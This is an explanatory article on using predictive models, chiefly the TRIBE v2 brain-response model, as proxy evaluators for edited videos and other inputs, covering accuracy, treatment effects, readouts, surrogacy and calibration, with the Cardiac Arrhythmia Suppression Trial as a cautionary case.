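# Using a predictive model to evaluate edited or synthetic inputs it has not been validated on

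## What it means to use a predictive model as an evaluator

A predictive model learns from cases where the answer has already been measured. For example, researchers play films to people in a brain scanner, or let a robot try to pick up a cup a few hundred times, and then fit a model that predicts the measurement from the input. A film-maker can then use the model as an evaluator by cutting the film differently, running both cuts through the model and keeping the one with the better predicted response. The prediction is used in place of a brain scan, and nobody has measured anything about the new cut.

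A predictive model serves as a proxy evaluator when its user compares inputs by its predictions instead of by measurements. An edited input, such as a new cut of an advert, is one that someone altered or generated on purpose, so the training data holds no measured outcome for it. The target outcome is what the user ultimately cares about, such as whether viewers remember an advert, click on it or donate, or how often a robot succeeds in a real kitchen.

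### The set-up in symbols

A researcher collects many pairs (x, y), where x is a real input and y is its measured outcome, and fits a function g whose predictions g(x) come as close as possible to y. Then somebody changes x into x′. The new input x′ has no measured outcome, but g still returns a prediction because it accepts any input in the right format.

That prediction is often too large to compare directly. TRIBE v2, a brain-response model from Meta that d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) describe in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, predicts activity at 20,484 points on the surface of the brain for each second of a video. Anyone who wants to know which of two videos does better has to pick a rule that turns all this into one number, for instance the average over one brain region and the whole clip. The rule is the readout. Write s(x)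 for the number that comes out. The model contrast of an edit is then

Δs = s(x′) − s(x),

the score of the edited input minus the score of the original. The user hopes to learn from it about the real effect: the change in the target outcome that the edit would cause if people saw it or if someone tried it in the world.

*BEND 2.0* (Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for DNA models, uses nearly the same notation: x for a reference sequence, x + δ for the edited one and Δy for the change that a laboratory would measure between them. The measured outcome, y, is usually what a biologist wants to change. For an advertiser using a brain-response model, y is brain activity, which is one step removed from the target outcome, such as sales.

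### Five kinds of proxy evaluator

Brain-response models take video, sound or text and predict what a scanner would record in a person who watches or listens. D'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 on many hours of recordings from each of 25 people, then tested it on 695 others.

Language models can stand in for the participants of an experiment. The researcher writes a prompt describing a person and their experimental condition, and the model returns an answer or the probability of an action. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, call these stand-ins "silicon subjects" and have them deliberate in groups about foreign policy.

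Reward models score chatbot answers. They are trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and one as rejected, and they give each answer a single number r (*RewardBench 2*, 2025). In the usual formulation, the predicted probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), which depends only on the difference between the two numbers.

Models of protein or DNA function are trained to predict a laboratory measurement, such as how active a gene is, from a sequence. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) presents one such model, which takes a million letters of DNA as input. AlphaGenome scores a mutation by comparing its predictions for the altered and reference sequences.

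Video models can simulate robots. A robot's policy is the program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In RoboWorld, a system by Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), the video model generates what the cameras would show after each movement, the policy reacts to the generated picture, and a second model grades the finished clip. Users usually compare policies this way, though some also edit the scene.

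### Why people use them

Researchers use a predictive model as an evaluator mostly because the real measurement is expensive. Every real robot trial needs a physical robot and a human operator, whereas Jeon and colleagues reran a benchmark of eight policies inside their video model in about 100 hours of computing on a single high-end chip. Randomised trials with people are even more expensive. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* that the cost, duration and logistics of such trials limit the questions researchers can ask.

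Speed matters most when there are many candidates. In one task of *BEND 2.0*, a single stretch of DNA allows nearly 600 one-letter changes, and AlphaGenome scores each in under a second.

Researchers also turn to predictive models when a measurement would be too risky or impossible to make. One example is testing whether a robot would put a piece of plastic on a stove. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a report by Google DeepMind, points out that physical tests of this kind can endanger the robot, its surroundings and people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers' hopes of using simulated participants to study groups that are hard to recruit, people of the past, and variants of the Stanford prison experiment too risky to run. The paper also distinguishes between using simulated results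 to replace human ones and using them only to decide which study to run next. The second use requires much less from the model.

### Held-out accuracy and correlation

The standard evidence that a predictive model works is held-out accuracy, which is how well its predictions match data set aside before training. When a dataset had no predefined split, D'Ascoli and colleagues held out a random 10% of the films, stories or podcasts, so that none of these appeared in training. For reward models, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of unseen answer pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Ties count as half, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

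When the outcome is a number, most researchers report a correlation. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points (s, y) follow a straight line:

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ),

where s̄ and ȳ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1. The rank correlation, usually Spearman's ρ, replaces every value by its place in the order and then applies the same formula, so it responds to order alone. Take four made-up items with scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and measured outcomes 10, 11, 12, 100. The order is perfect and ρ is 1, while r is about 0.79, because the last point sits far off any line through the others. Neither number changes if every score doubles or rises by ten. A high correlation is therefore compatible with predictions that are all much too high or much too low.

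Jeon and colleagues compared RoboWorld with a leaderboard of real robot trials for eight policies and report a Pearson correlation of r = 0.989 and a Spearman rank correlation of ρ = 0.970. Swapping one pair of neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking of eight gives ρ = 0.976. The agreement is impressive, though eight policies is a small sample.

Avsec and colleagues compared AlphaGenome's scores with the measured effects of 17,675 natural variants on gene activity and found a correlation of ρ = 0.50. When they compared only the sizes of the effects, ρ fell to 0.10, so most of the agreement came from predicting whether activity goes up or down. The score is probably much less useful than 0.50 suggests for choosing among edits that all change activity in the same direction.

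Held-out accuracy is an average over a sample, so it describes the population the sample came from. If the held-out films are a random tenth of a collection, the accuracy on them estimates how well the model predicts films in that collection. Hullman and colleagues describe a rigorous version of this, in which researchers define a finite population of scenarios in advance, draw some at random and measure those. The result then applies to the rest of that population with an ordinary margin of error, even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios. This guarantee does not extend to scenarios outside the population, and edited inputs are usually outside it because somebody made them afterwards, often to produce something the collection did not contain.

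A model's accuracy can vary a lot even between closely related kinds of input. *DualEval* (2026) found that one reward model agreed with human preferences in 87.5% of mathematics pairs and 73.9% of coding pairs. In protein design, *Multi-Objective Protein Optimization via Modular Diffusion Steering* (2026) warns that its own predictor, trained only on data near one reference sequence, becomes less reliable as designs move further from that sequence. For robot simulators, the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that agreement with real rankings depends on which policies are tested.

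*Testing Causal Theories with Learned Proxies* (Knox, Lucas and Cho, 2022) describes the same problem in political science, in a case that involves no editing. One way to measure the slant of television news is to compare its wording with partisan speeches in the US Congress. Congress seldom discusses local policy, so the score may mean little for a report about a town's school budget. The researchers who used this measure on television stations applied it only to national stories.

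### The average treatment effect

The real effect of an edit has a standard definition in statistics. Give each person i two potential outcomes: Yᵢ(1), what would happen if that person saw the edited version, and Yᵢ(0), what would happen with the original. The average treatment effect is

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

the average difference over the population of interest. The trouble is that each person supplies only one of the two. Once someone has watched the edited video, nobody can find out how the same person would have responded to seeing the original first.

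Comparing people who happened to watch each version does not solve this. Perhaps the longer cut attracts viewers who already care about the subject, and they would have remembered more whichever version they saw. A randomised experiment removes the problem by letting chance decide. Let T be 1 for people who get the edit and 0 for the others. Because a coin toss has no connection with anyone's potential outcomes, the people with T = 1 are, on average, just like everybody else, so

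E[Y | T = 1] = E[Y(1)] and E[Y | T = 0] = E[Y(0)].

Subtracting the second average from the first gives τ. Statisticians say that randomisation identifies the effect, meaning that the difference between two computable averages equals a quantity that nobody can observe directly. This holds if one person's treatment does not influence another's outcome and people do not drop out of one group more than the other.

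Identifying a causal effect does not guarantee a precise estimate of it. In a Swedish trial that Batistoni and colleagues reanalysed, a payment of 200 kronor raised COVID-19 vaccination by 4.7 percentage points in a sample of 4,972 people. The estimated effects of four other treatments ranged from −2.1 to +0.8 points, and even with that many participants, none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

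A proxy evaluator seems to escape both difficulties. It can score both versions for the same simulated viewer, as often as its user likes. But each score is a prediction with its own error. Suppose that the score and the target outcome are on the same scale, and write e(x) for the error on input x. Then

Δs = τ + e(x′) − e(x).

Subtracting the model's prediction for the original input from its prediction for the edited one cancels any error the two share, but any change in error caused by the edit remains in the difference. Held-out accuracy measures how large the model's error tends to be on real inputs, but not whether that error changes when someone edits one. The effects people look for are often smaller than the typical error.

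Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used the same simulations to measure how well language models predict individual answers and how well they estimate treatment effects. Three small models, now well behind the best, predicted the answers of 59,508 people in 62 countries to questions about climate change, with and without 11 interventions. On a 100-point scale, their predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points, about the same as two simple regressions, which were off by 23 to 24. Their estimates of the average treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with a little over 4 for the regressions. Across countries, prompts and models, the rank correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.10.

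The same gap appeared in genetics. *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions* (2021) introduced Enformer, a predecessor of AlphaGenome. Enformer's predictions reached a correlation of 0.85 with measured gene activity, against about 0.94 for repeated laboratory measurements. That test mostly compares different genes. *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* (2023) instead compared the same gene across 421 people, whose DNA differs by small natural edits. Enformer and three similar models did poorly on this comparison and often got the direction of the difference wrong. *Personalized gene expression prediction in the era of deep learning* (2026), a review, attributes this to training data that contained no differences between individuals. The problem can be at least partly fixed. *Fine-tuning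 sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data* (2026) found that further training on people's own genomes and measured gene activity brought Enformer up to about the level of simple linear models.

### An invented example: one video, five edits

Suppose a health department has a short video with advice on avoiding infection, and its target outcome is how many viewers remember the advice. The department, the video and all the numbers here are invented. An editor makes five versions, A to E, that change features such as the opening shot, the music and the pace. The department has no time for a trial, so it runs the original and the five edits through a brain-response model, applies a readout to score each one, and subtracts the original's score from each edit's score.

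| Edit (invented example) | Model contrast |
|---|---|
| A | +0.12 |
| B | +0.10 |
| C | +0.03 |
| D | +0.01 |
| E | −0.07 |

Somebody at the department will want to act on this table, and there are three different questions they might put to it.

Choosing the best edit requires comparing the edits with one another, and the choice between the top two, A and B, depends on a gap of 0.02.

Testing whether the best edit beats the original means comparing an edited video with an unedited one. An evaluator could rank all five edits correctly and still get this comparison wrong, for instance if running a video through the editing software slightly raised its score, whatever the edit.

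The department wants to know how many more viewers would remember the advice, such as four more in every hundred. The 0.12 in the table is in units of the readout, and nothing in the set-up so far converts those units into numbers of viewers.

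## Working out what the score measures

In the invented example, edit A scored 0.12 higher than the original video. That number is an exact fact about the model. Anyone who runs the same two files through the same release, with the same settings and the same readout, will get 0.12 again. It has no margin of error either, since nobody drew a sample of viewers to compute it. But the health department wants to know about viewers, and several steps separate the 0.12 from what they remember:

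edit → predicted response → readout → target outcome.

A computer carries out the first two steps. The edit changes the predicted brain response, and the readout reduces that response to one number. Each step also involves a claim about people that rerunning the code can't test. The first is that a real viewer's brain would respond to the edit as predicted. The second is that the readout picks out the part of the response related to memory. The third is that more viewers remember the advice when that part is stronger.

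Each link needs its own evidence. A model could predict brain scans perfectly and still be useless for predicting recall, for instance if the readout mostly tracked the picture's brightness. TRIBE v2, Meta's brain-response model, is a good example because researchers have tested it at several of these links and a number of advert-scoring tools already use it.

### What goes into TRIBE v2 and what comes out

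Software extracts the soundtrack from the user's video file and transcribes any speech, with a time for each word. Three existing AI models then convert the pictures, sound and words into lists of numbers, twice for every second of video. D'Ascoli and colleagues left those models unchanged and trained another network on their outputs to predict activity across the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Activity here means the change in blood oxygen that functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records, which peaks about five seconds after its cause.

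Some design choices limit what a model contrast can detect. To keep the data manageable, d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged the picture features over the whole frame, which discards information about where things are, so moving a logo from one corner to another may hardly change the prediction. They also standardised the scanner recordings before training by subtracting each point's session average and dividing by its standard deviation. A predicted value of 0.1 therefore means a tenth of a standard deviation above that point's session average.

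The paper also covers 8,802 points in regions beneath the cortex, including the hippocampus, the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens, which researchers associate with memory, emotion and reward. The model Meta released does not predict these points. According to the documentation of *tribev2 0.0.4*, a third-party version of the software, predicting them requires a separately trained model. Fernandez offers one in *TRIBE v2 Subcortical Head (Lahner)*, but cautions that its behaviour is specific to the kind of participants in its training data.

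D'Ascoli and colleagues also point out that their model treats the brain as a "passive observer" and does not include behaviour, so it does not cover how the brain's response relates to what viewers do or remember.

### Training data and accuracy

Meta trained TRIBE v2 on 25 people and tested it on 695 others. People often add the two groups together and say it was trained on 720, and the Brain Encoding Response Generator's documentation page *fmri dascoli 2026 tribe v2* repeats the mistake. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) probably encouraged it by mentioning a dataset of "more than 700 healthy volunteers" without saying how many were used for training.

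The correct figures strengthen the evidence about new viewers, because 695 people is a large test group. They also show that the training material was narrow. Four people watched the sitcom *Friends* and four films, which made up about 65 of the 101 hours of video. Ten others watched three-second clips, three watched silent clips, and eight listened to podcast stories.

The headline accuracy figure is a group correlation near 0.4, on a dataset of 176 people who watched films in an unusually powerful scanner. To calculate it, d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged the participants' recordings and correlated this average with the model's prediction. A typical participant's recording correlated only about half as well with the group, so the prediction was closer to the average response than most individual recordings were. That is impressive, but a single scan is a fairly easy baseline to beat because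 it contains a lot of noise.

At a point where the correlation is 0.4, a linear fit to the prediction accounts for 0.4² = 16% of the variation in the average response. The remaining 84% is partly measurement noise and partly model error. The correlation also measures how well the prediction follows a film as its scenes change, for example from a quiet landscape to a shouting face, whereas two cuts of the same advert usually differ much less than those scenes do.

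### Classic experiments in simulation

D'Ascoli and colleagues also simulated some standard brain-scanning experiments. In the visual ones, they fed the model pictures that appeared for one second every eight seconds. For each category of picture, they then subtracted the predicted response to other categories from the predicted response to that category. The model recovered the areas known from real scans: the fusiform face area for faces, the parahippocampal place area for places, the extrastriate body area for bodies and the visual word-form area for written characters.

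In the language experiments, speech activated the expected language areas more than other sounds did. Sentences about emotional pain activated the temporo-parietal junction and the middle temporal gyrus more than sentences about physical pain did. Sentences produced a more left-sided response than word lists, and complex sentences activated Broca's area more than simple ones did. One of the speech comparisons is a weaker test than the others because it used clips from a dataset also used in training.

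These results are the best evidence for the first link, because each is a kind of model contrast. Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026), in *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, tried the same with charts and reproduced the direction of 11 of 14 effects. But a face and a house have very little in common, whereas an edited advert shares most of its footage with the original.

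### From brain regions to named scores

An advertiser can do little with 20,484 numbers per second, so several public tools turn them into a handful of scores with names like "attention" and "emotion". *Ad Brain Scorer* publishes its recipe. It sorts the points into seven groups using a standard map of the brain, standardises each group's activity against the global mean, and squeezes the result into a range from 0 to 1. One way to write this is

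z = (a − m) / σ, score = 1 / (1 + e^−z),

where a is the group's predicted activity, m is the mean over all the points and σ is their standard deviation. A group with average activity gets 0.5.

If m comes from the same advert, which is the natural reading of the recipe, an edit that raises activity equally everywhere changes none of the scores, because a and m rise together. Removing the music would lower activity in the auditory areas and therefore lower m, so the "Visual Attention" score could go up even if the visual response stayed the same. This step therefore distorts the comparisons between adverts that the tool's instructions call for.

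Another tool, *TRIBE v2* Creative Neural Scoring, gives scores out of 100. Its public example is a still advert for a holiday home, which it ran through the model as a 7.5-second video. The advert got 45.2 for emotion, 23.7 for attention, 0.0 for social and 27.1 overall. The raw values behind the emotion score start at +0.001 and fall to −0.052, relative to a baseline of zero. So the advert's highest score comes from regions whose predicted activity was mostly slightly below baseline. The accompanying analysis attributes the score to the "aspirational messaging" about owning a $2 million home, but the calculation doesn't test that explanation.

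The same tool includes the amygdala in its emotion score and the hippocampus in its memorability score, though all of its 20,484 points lie on the cortex. NeuralPrint also describes its output as 20,484 cortical points, but it displays a percentage for the amygdala beside an "Emotional Impact" score of 78 out of 100.

Even with the right regions, every named score adds an inference from activity in a region to a mental state. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference, and it is weak whenever many different things activate the region. Suppose a region is active in 90% of the moments when a viewer is paying attention and in 80% of the moments when they are not, and that viewers pay attention half the time. (These numbers are made up.) By Bayes' rule, the probability that a viewer is paying attention, given that the region is active, is

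0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53.

The activity has raised the probability from 0.50 to 0.53. TRIBE v2's simulated experiments suggest what else could raise some of the tools' scores.

| Score | Regions behind it | Inference it adds | Another reason it could rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Visual Attention" (*Ad Brain Scorer*) | Occipital cortex | A stronger visual response means more attention | The picture is brighter or busier |
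| "Memory Encoding" (*Ad Brain Scorer*) | Parahippocampal and fusiform areas, temporal pole | The viewer is storing the advert in memory | A building or a face appears |
| "Language Comprehension" (*Ad Brain Scorer*) | Broca's area, angular and supramarginal gyri | The viewer understands the message | The sentences are more complicated |
| "Emotion" (Creative Neural Scoring) | Amygdala, insula, anterior cingulate, orbitofrontal cortex | The advert moves the viewer | The viewer is in pain or making an effort |

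The language score is the most problematic of these because a more convoluted slogan could raise it, even though *Ad Brain Scorer* presents it as a sign of a clear message.

In *From metric to model*, Ramsøy (2026) accepts that a measure can be useful even when it is unclear what it measures, provided that it forecasts a stated outcome well and its makers describe it as a forecast. If they call it "memory encoding", they need evidence that it measures memory, because creative teams will change an advert based on that name. Ramsøy, who works at the advert-testing company Neurons, also cites a comparison in which several companies measured "engagement" for the same adverts and got results that hardly correlated with one another.

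### Fitting the readout to an outcome

A researcher can fit the readout to measured outcomes instead of choosing brain regions by name. Rodrigues (2026), in *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, did this for memorability, meaning how likely people are to recognise a short clip when they see it again. Rodrigues ran 499 clips from the Memento10k collection and 820 from VideoMem through TRIBE v2, then fitted a linear regression from the predicted brain activity to each clip's measured memorability. On clips left out of the fitting, the rank correlation between predicted and measured memorability was 0.544 for Memento10k and 0.415 for VideoMem, so the predicted activity contains information about which clips people will recognise.

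That information may already have been in the pictures, so Rodrigues fitted the same kind of regression to the output of V-JEPA 2, the visual model inside TRIBE v2, before it was converted into predicted brain activity. This regression did better than the one using predicted brain activity on Memento10k (0.594) and worse on VideoMem (0.368). Rodrigues had planned the analysis around the prediction that brain activity would do better on Memento10k, and reports that this prediction was wrong. The result is a little surprising, because the three-second clips in TRIBE v2's training data came from Memento10k.

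The fitted readouts did not always work on the other collection. The one fitted to predicted brain activity on Memento10k reached 0.377 on VideoMem, but the one fitted on VideoMem reached only 0.139 on Memento10k, where the purely visual version reached 0.450. Including the timing of the predicted response was also no better than using its average alone. Rodrigues explains that the brain's memory-related response to a clip comes within 250 to 600 milliseconds, while the model produces three or four values for a three-second clip. The model could easily fail to capture the effect of an edit that works through split-second timing.

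This is the most relevant evidence so far for the hypothetical health department's question about memory, and it supports using a readout fitted to videos like the department's own. But Rodrigues compared different clips rather than versions of the same clip, and a viewer can recognise a clip without remembering any advice in it.

### The YouTube replay study

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested the last link with a simple fixed readout. They cite the paper on the first version of TRIBE, but the model they ran was the second. They name the released TRIBE v2 file, and their output has 20,484 points, whereas the first version predicted activity in 1,000 larger areas. (They also say, wrongly, that more than 700 people were in the training data.)

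They took the first minute of each of 48 YouTube videos, 17 of them music videos and the rest from ten other categories. For each second t they computed

e(t) = √( (1/V) Σᵥ P(t, v)² ),

where P(t, v) is the predicted activity at point v and V is 20,484. This is large whenever the predicted response is far from zero in either direction. They compared the curve with YouTube's "most replayed" graph, which shows how often viewers return to each part of a video.

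Both curves tend to follow a video's timeline regardless of its content. People replay openings, and the predicted response often declines as a clip goes on. Sahu and Pandey therefore fitted a quadratic curve in time to each series and correlated what was left over. This partial correlation averaged +0.058 across the videos, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.15. The average was +0.040 for the loudness of the soundtrack, which takes almost no computation, and −0.061 for the amount of motion in the picture. The difference between the predicted response and loudness was well within chance (p = 0.74).

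Other fixed readouts did no better. Sahu and Pandey tried five brain networks and three regions associated with value and salience, and the highest correlation was +0.088. In an early trial with only music videos, they had seen correlations of 0.3 to 0.8 before correcting for time, but those correlations came from viewers replaying the intros.

Sahu and Pandey then fitted a readout, as Rodrigues had done. Trained on 47 videos and tested on the one left out, it reached an average correlation of 0.47. Three checks showed that it had learned the shape replay graphs have in common rather than anything specific to a video. A dummy predictor that used no brain input and output the average replay curve of the other videos also reached 0.47. When the researchers compared each video's prediction with the replay curves of different videos, the correlation was still 0.32. When they replaced the quadratic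 with a more flexible curve, which removed more of the shared timeline, the readout's correlation fell to 0.14 for the right video and was 0.15 for the wrong ones.

A result near zero might only mean that a study was too small or its outcome too noisy. The replay graphs were fairly reliable. Sahu and Pandey compared odd and even markers on each graph and estimated a reliability of 0.82, so a perfect predictor could have reached a correlation of about √0.82 ≈ 0.9. The data were about three times more likely if there was no relation than under the standard alternative they tested. They had hoped to rule out effects above 0.10, but their 90% interval, from −0.02 to 0.14, only excludes those above roughly 0.14, so a weak relation remains possible.

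Sahu and Pandey describe other limits of the study. YouTube shows a replay graph only for popular videos, and those in the study had between 80,000 and 9 billion views, which makes it hard to test whether the model can distinguish popular videos from unpopular ones. When they tried, they found a rank correlation of −0.09 between a video's average predicted response and its views. The replay graph is also a biased record of interest, since people rewind for many reasons, and the released model leaves out the reward regions beneath the cortex. Even so, the study directly tests this kind of score as a measure of engagement, and anyone selling it as one now needs to address the result.

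### Forecasts from measured brain activity

Researchers who scanned people have had more success. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, used scans from two earlier experiments, in which 37 people decided whether to fund crowdfunding projects and 40 decided whether to watch videos. They also collected choices about the same items from 2,956 and 992 people online. Activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast the online choices in both cases, with standardised coefficients of 0.66 and 0.51. The scanned participants' own choices did not reliably forecast them (0.32 and −0.07).

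Genevsky and colleagues explain this by splitting the value that person i puts on option o into a shared part and a personal part:

U(i, o) = V(o) + V(i, o).

In a small laboratory group, the personal parts do not average out, so they add noise to the forecast. The accumbens seems to reflect mainly the shared part, since its responses varied less from person to person than those of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Activity there helped predict what an individual chose but did not forecast the crowd's behavior. This is a problem for *Ad Brain Scorer*, whose "Reward & Motivation" score has to rely on nearby frontal areas because the released model does not include the accumbens.

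Other studies have used EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. *Engaging narratives evoke similar neural activity and lead to similar time perception* used the similarity between 20 viewers' EEG signals to predict engagement from moment to moment in ten videos, which makes it a closer match to the replay study. *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data* found that a measure from the front of the head correlated with the money start-up pitches later raised at r = 0.66, compared with 0.46 for viewers' own predictions. However, the reported p-values imply only about 14 pitches, and similarity between viewers did not predict the money raised. *Your Brain on the Movies* describes an earlier study of film trailers in which the EEG measures explained less than 2% of the variance.

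Makers of scoring tools sometimes cite forecasting studies that measured brain activity as support for their predicted scores. NeuroPeer's *Technical Manifesto* defines a "Hook Score" as accumbens activity in the first three seconds of a video, and labels this mapping as its own interpretation. NeuroPeer's sales page, *Predict how brains respond to your content*, supports the score with a 2020 study by Tong and colleagues, who measured brain activity in people. Ramsøy objects to this use of the evidence. The forecasting studies found useful information in measured brain activity, but none of the researchers built a system that could obtain it from a new advert without scanning anyone.

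Sahu and Pandey think that a predicted response may lose the signal because the model learns to match an average viewer, and so drops what is peculiar to one person or one moment. To find where the signal is lost, they fitted readouts to the three streams that TRIBE v2 starts from. They found a hint of video-specific information in the pictures, with a correlation of 0.12 for the right video and 0.05 for the wrong ones (p = 0.06), but none in the sound, the words or the predicted brain activity. They also built separate models for four people who had watched *Friends* in a scanner, and found that the viewers' predicted responses did not become more alike at the moments people replay (r = −0.04).

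The averaging explanation is plausible for differences between viewers, but it is hard to reconcile with Genevsky and colleagues' account. If the useful signal is the part that people share, an average should preserve it. The missing accumbens seems at least as likely an explanation, and Sahu and Pandey list it among their main limitations. The two studies also had different aims. Genevsky and colleagues forecast which items people would choose, while the replay study was a search for moments within a video.

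### Writing down each link

Before acting on a model contrast, the user should write out each link between the edit and the target outcome, with the evidence for it. The first entry should include the exact release, settings, files and readout formula, because nobody can reproduce the number without them. Each later entry should name a study or measurement that tested that particular link, and note how close its material was to the edits in question. A good correlation with brain scans, for example, should not be listed as evidence for a claim about memory. If no study or measurement has tested a link, the entry should be "none".

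For the health department, which is invented, the list might look like this if it used TRIBE v2 and averaged one brain region.

| Link (invented example) | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Edit A changes the score by +0.12 | The same files and code give the same number | Nothing |
| Viewers' brains respond to the edit as predicted | Group correlation near 0.4; simulated experiments with very different inputs | Scans of people watching two versions of one video |
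| The readout reflects memory | None for this region; Rodrigues fitted a different readout to clip recognition | A test of the department's own readout |
| A higher score means more viewers remember the advice | None; the nearest test, on YouTube replays, found no clear relation | Recall measured after different versions |

The list covers only effects reflected in the score. An edit could also change what people remember in a way the readout doesn't measure, which is the problem of surrogacy.

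## What would make a score difference an effect on people

Suppose the invented health department had records of past experiments in which it randomly assigned viewers to see either a video or an edited version, then later asked them what they remembered. It could score all those videos with the brain-response model and plot recall against score. If every extra 0.1 on the score corresponded to 2 more viewers in 100 remembering the advice, edit A's +0.12 would correspond to about 2.4 more viewers in 100.

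That would convert units of the readout into numbers of viewers, but past experiments can be a bad guide to a new edit. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) work out what has to be true for the conversion to give the real effect. They studied when a language model's predictions could replace users in an A/B test, a randomised experiment comparing two versions of something. Their results also cover models that return the same number every time, so they apply to brain-response models too.

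### Surrogacy, comparability and calibration

As before, T is 1 for the edited version and 0 for the original, and Y is the target outcome. S is the score, and C is whatever the researcher knows about a viewer beforehand, such as age.

If the model's answers had exactly the same distribution as people's answers, any analysis that works on people would work on the model. Persson and colleagues consider such a match unrealistic. They show that two weaker conditions are enough if the researcher also uses a function learned from human data.

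Surrogacy is the condition that the edit changes the target outcome only in ways the score captures. In symbols,

Y ⊥ T | C, S.

Among viewers with the same characteristics and the same score, knowing which version they saw gives no further information about the outcome.

The calibration function converts a score into an expected outcome:

μ(c, s) = E[Y | C = c, S = s],

where the average is over real people in past experiments. Learning it is an ordinary regression problem. It also takes care of scale, so a score that is always three times too high does no harm.

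Comparability requires the relation between score and target outcome to be the same for the new edits as for past data, so that μ still applies. The past data must also contain scores in the same range as the new ones, or the regression will have no data to fit there.

If both conditions hold, the theorem gives the real effect as

τ = E[μ(C, S) | T = 1] − E[μ(C, S) | T = 0],

with both averages taken over scores from the model. In words: score both versions, convert every score into an expected outcome, average each set and subtract.

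The proof is short. For the edited version, it goes

E[Y(1) | C] = E[Y | C, T = 1]
= E[ E[Y | C, S, T = 1] | C, T = 1 ]
= E[ E[Y | C, S] | C, T = 1 ]
= E[ μ(C, S) | C, T = 1 ].

The first line holds because of randomisation. The second splits the viewers by score, takes the average outcome at each score, and then averages those averages, which leaves the overall average unchanged. The third drops T from the inner average, which is valid under surrogacy. The fourth replaces that average with the function learned from past data, which is valid under comparability. For the new edit, the last line requires only scores, not measured outcomes. Averaging over C and doing the same for T = 0 gives the theorem.

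A brain-response model gives each video one score, whoever is watching. A past experiment that compared two videos therefore provides only two points on the calibration curve, even if it had a million viewers. The department would need many past experiments to learn μ.

Persson and colleagues think that whether a model satisfies surrogacy depends a lot on its training. A general-purpose language model is unlikely to satisfy it. Further training on a company's records of user behaviour makes the predictions more realistic, but the model learns little about the effects of changes if the records contain no experiments. Training on past experiments gives the best chance of satisfying surrogacy, especially if the new change resembles the old ones. TRIBE v2's training data contained no edited pairs and no outcomes beyond the brain scans, so the case for surrogacy is weak.

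### A score that rises while donations fall

Here is a made-up case of surrogacy failing. A charity has found that each extra point of predicted arousal in its adverts brings in half a donation more per thousand viewers. An editor adds some distressing footage, and predicted arousal goes up by 10 points, which is worth 5 donations. But the footage also puts some viewers off the charity altogether, and that costs 8 donations. The real effect is

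τ = 0.5 × 10 − 8 = −3.

The calibrated estimate is +5. It has the wrong sign even if the model predicts arousal correctly and the calibration correctly converts arousal into donations, because the −8 effect on donations doesn't operate through the score. Scoring more simulated viewers would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct its sign.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines the surrogate paradox as a case in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is positively associated with the true outcome, yet makes the true outcome worse; in the best-known example, the treatment caused deaths.

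### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart-attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this (*Preliminary report*, 1989). The investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients and, for 1,727 of them, found one that suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned those patients to continue with the drug or take a placebo.

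After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking placebos. The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial.

The drugs had already suppressed extra beats, the surrogate, in everyone in the comparison, so an initial failure to suppress them can't explain the deaths. It also would have been hard to work out by reasoning alone how the drugs caused those deaths. The later report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), still lists the mechanism as unknown. It also found no difference between the groups in non-fatal events such as fainting, angina or further heart attacks, so those would have given no warning.

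Surrogates can also miss benefits. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) describes a trial of interferon gamma for chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder. The drug was highly effective at preventing serious infections, but the laboratory markers that were supposed to explain its effect did not change.

### Prentice's criterion

*Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed that a measure should be called a "surrogate" only if a test for a treatment effect on it is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. In practice, this means that the rate of the true outcome should not depend on the treatment once the surrogate's history is known. The surrogacy condition in Persson and colleagues' theorem is this criterion, with the model's score as the surrogate.

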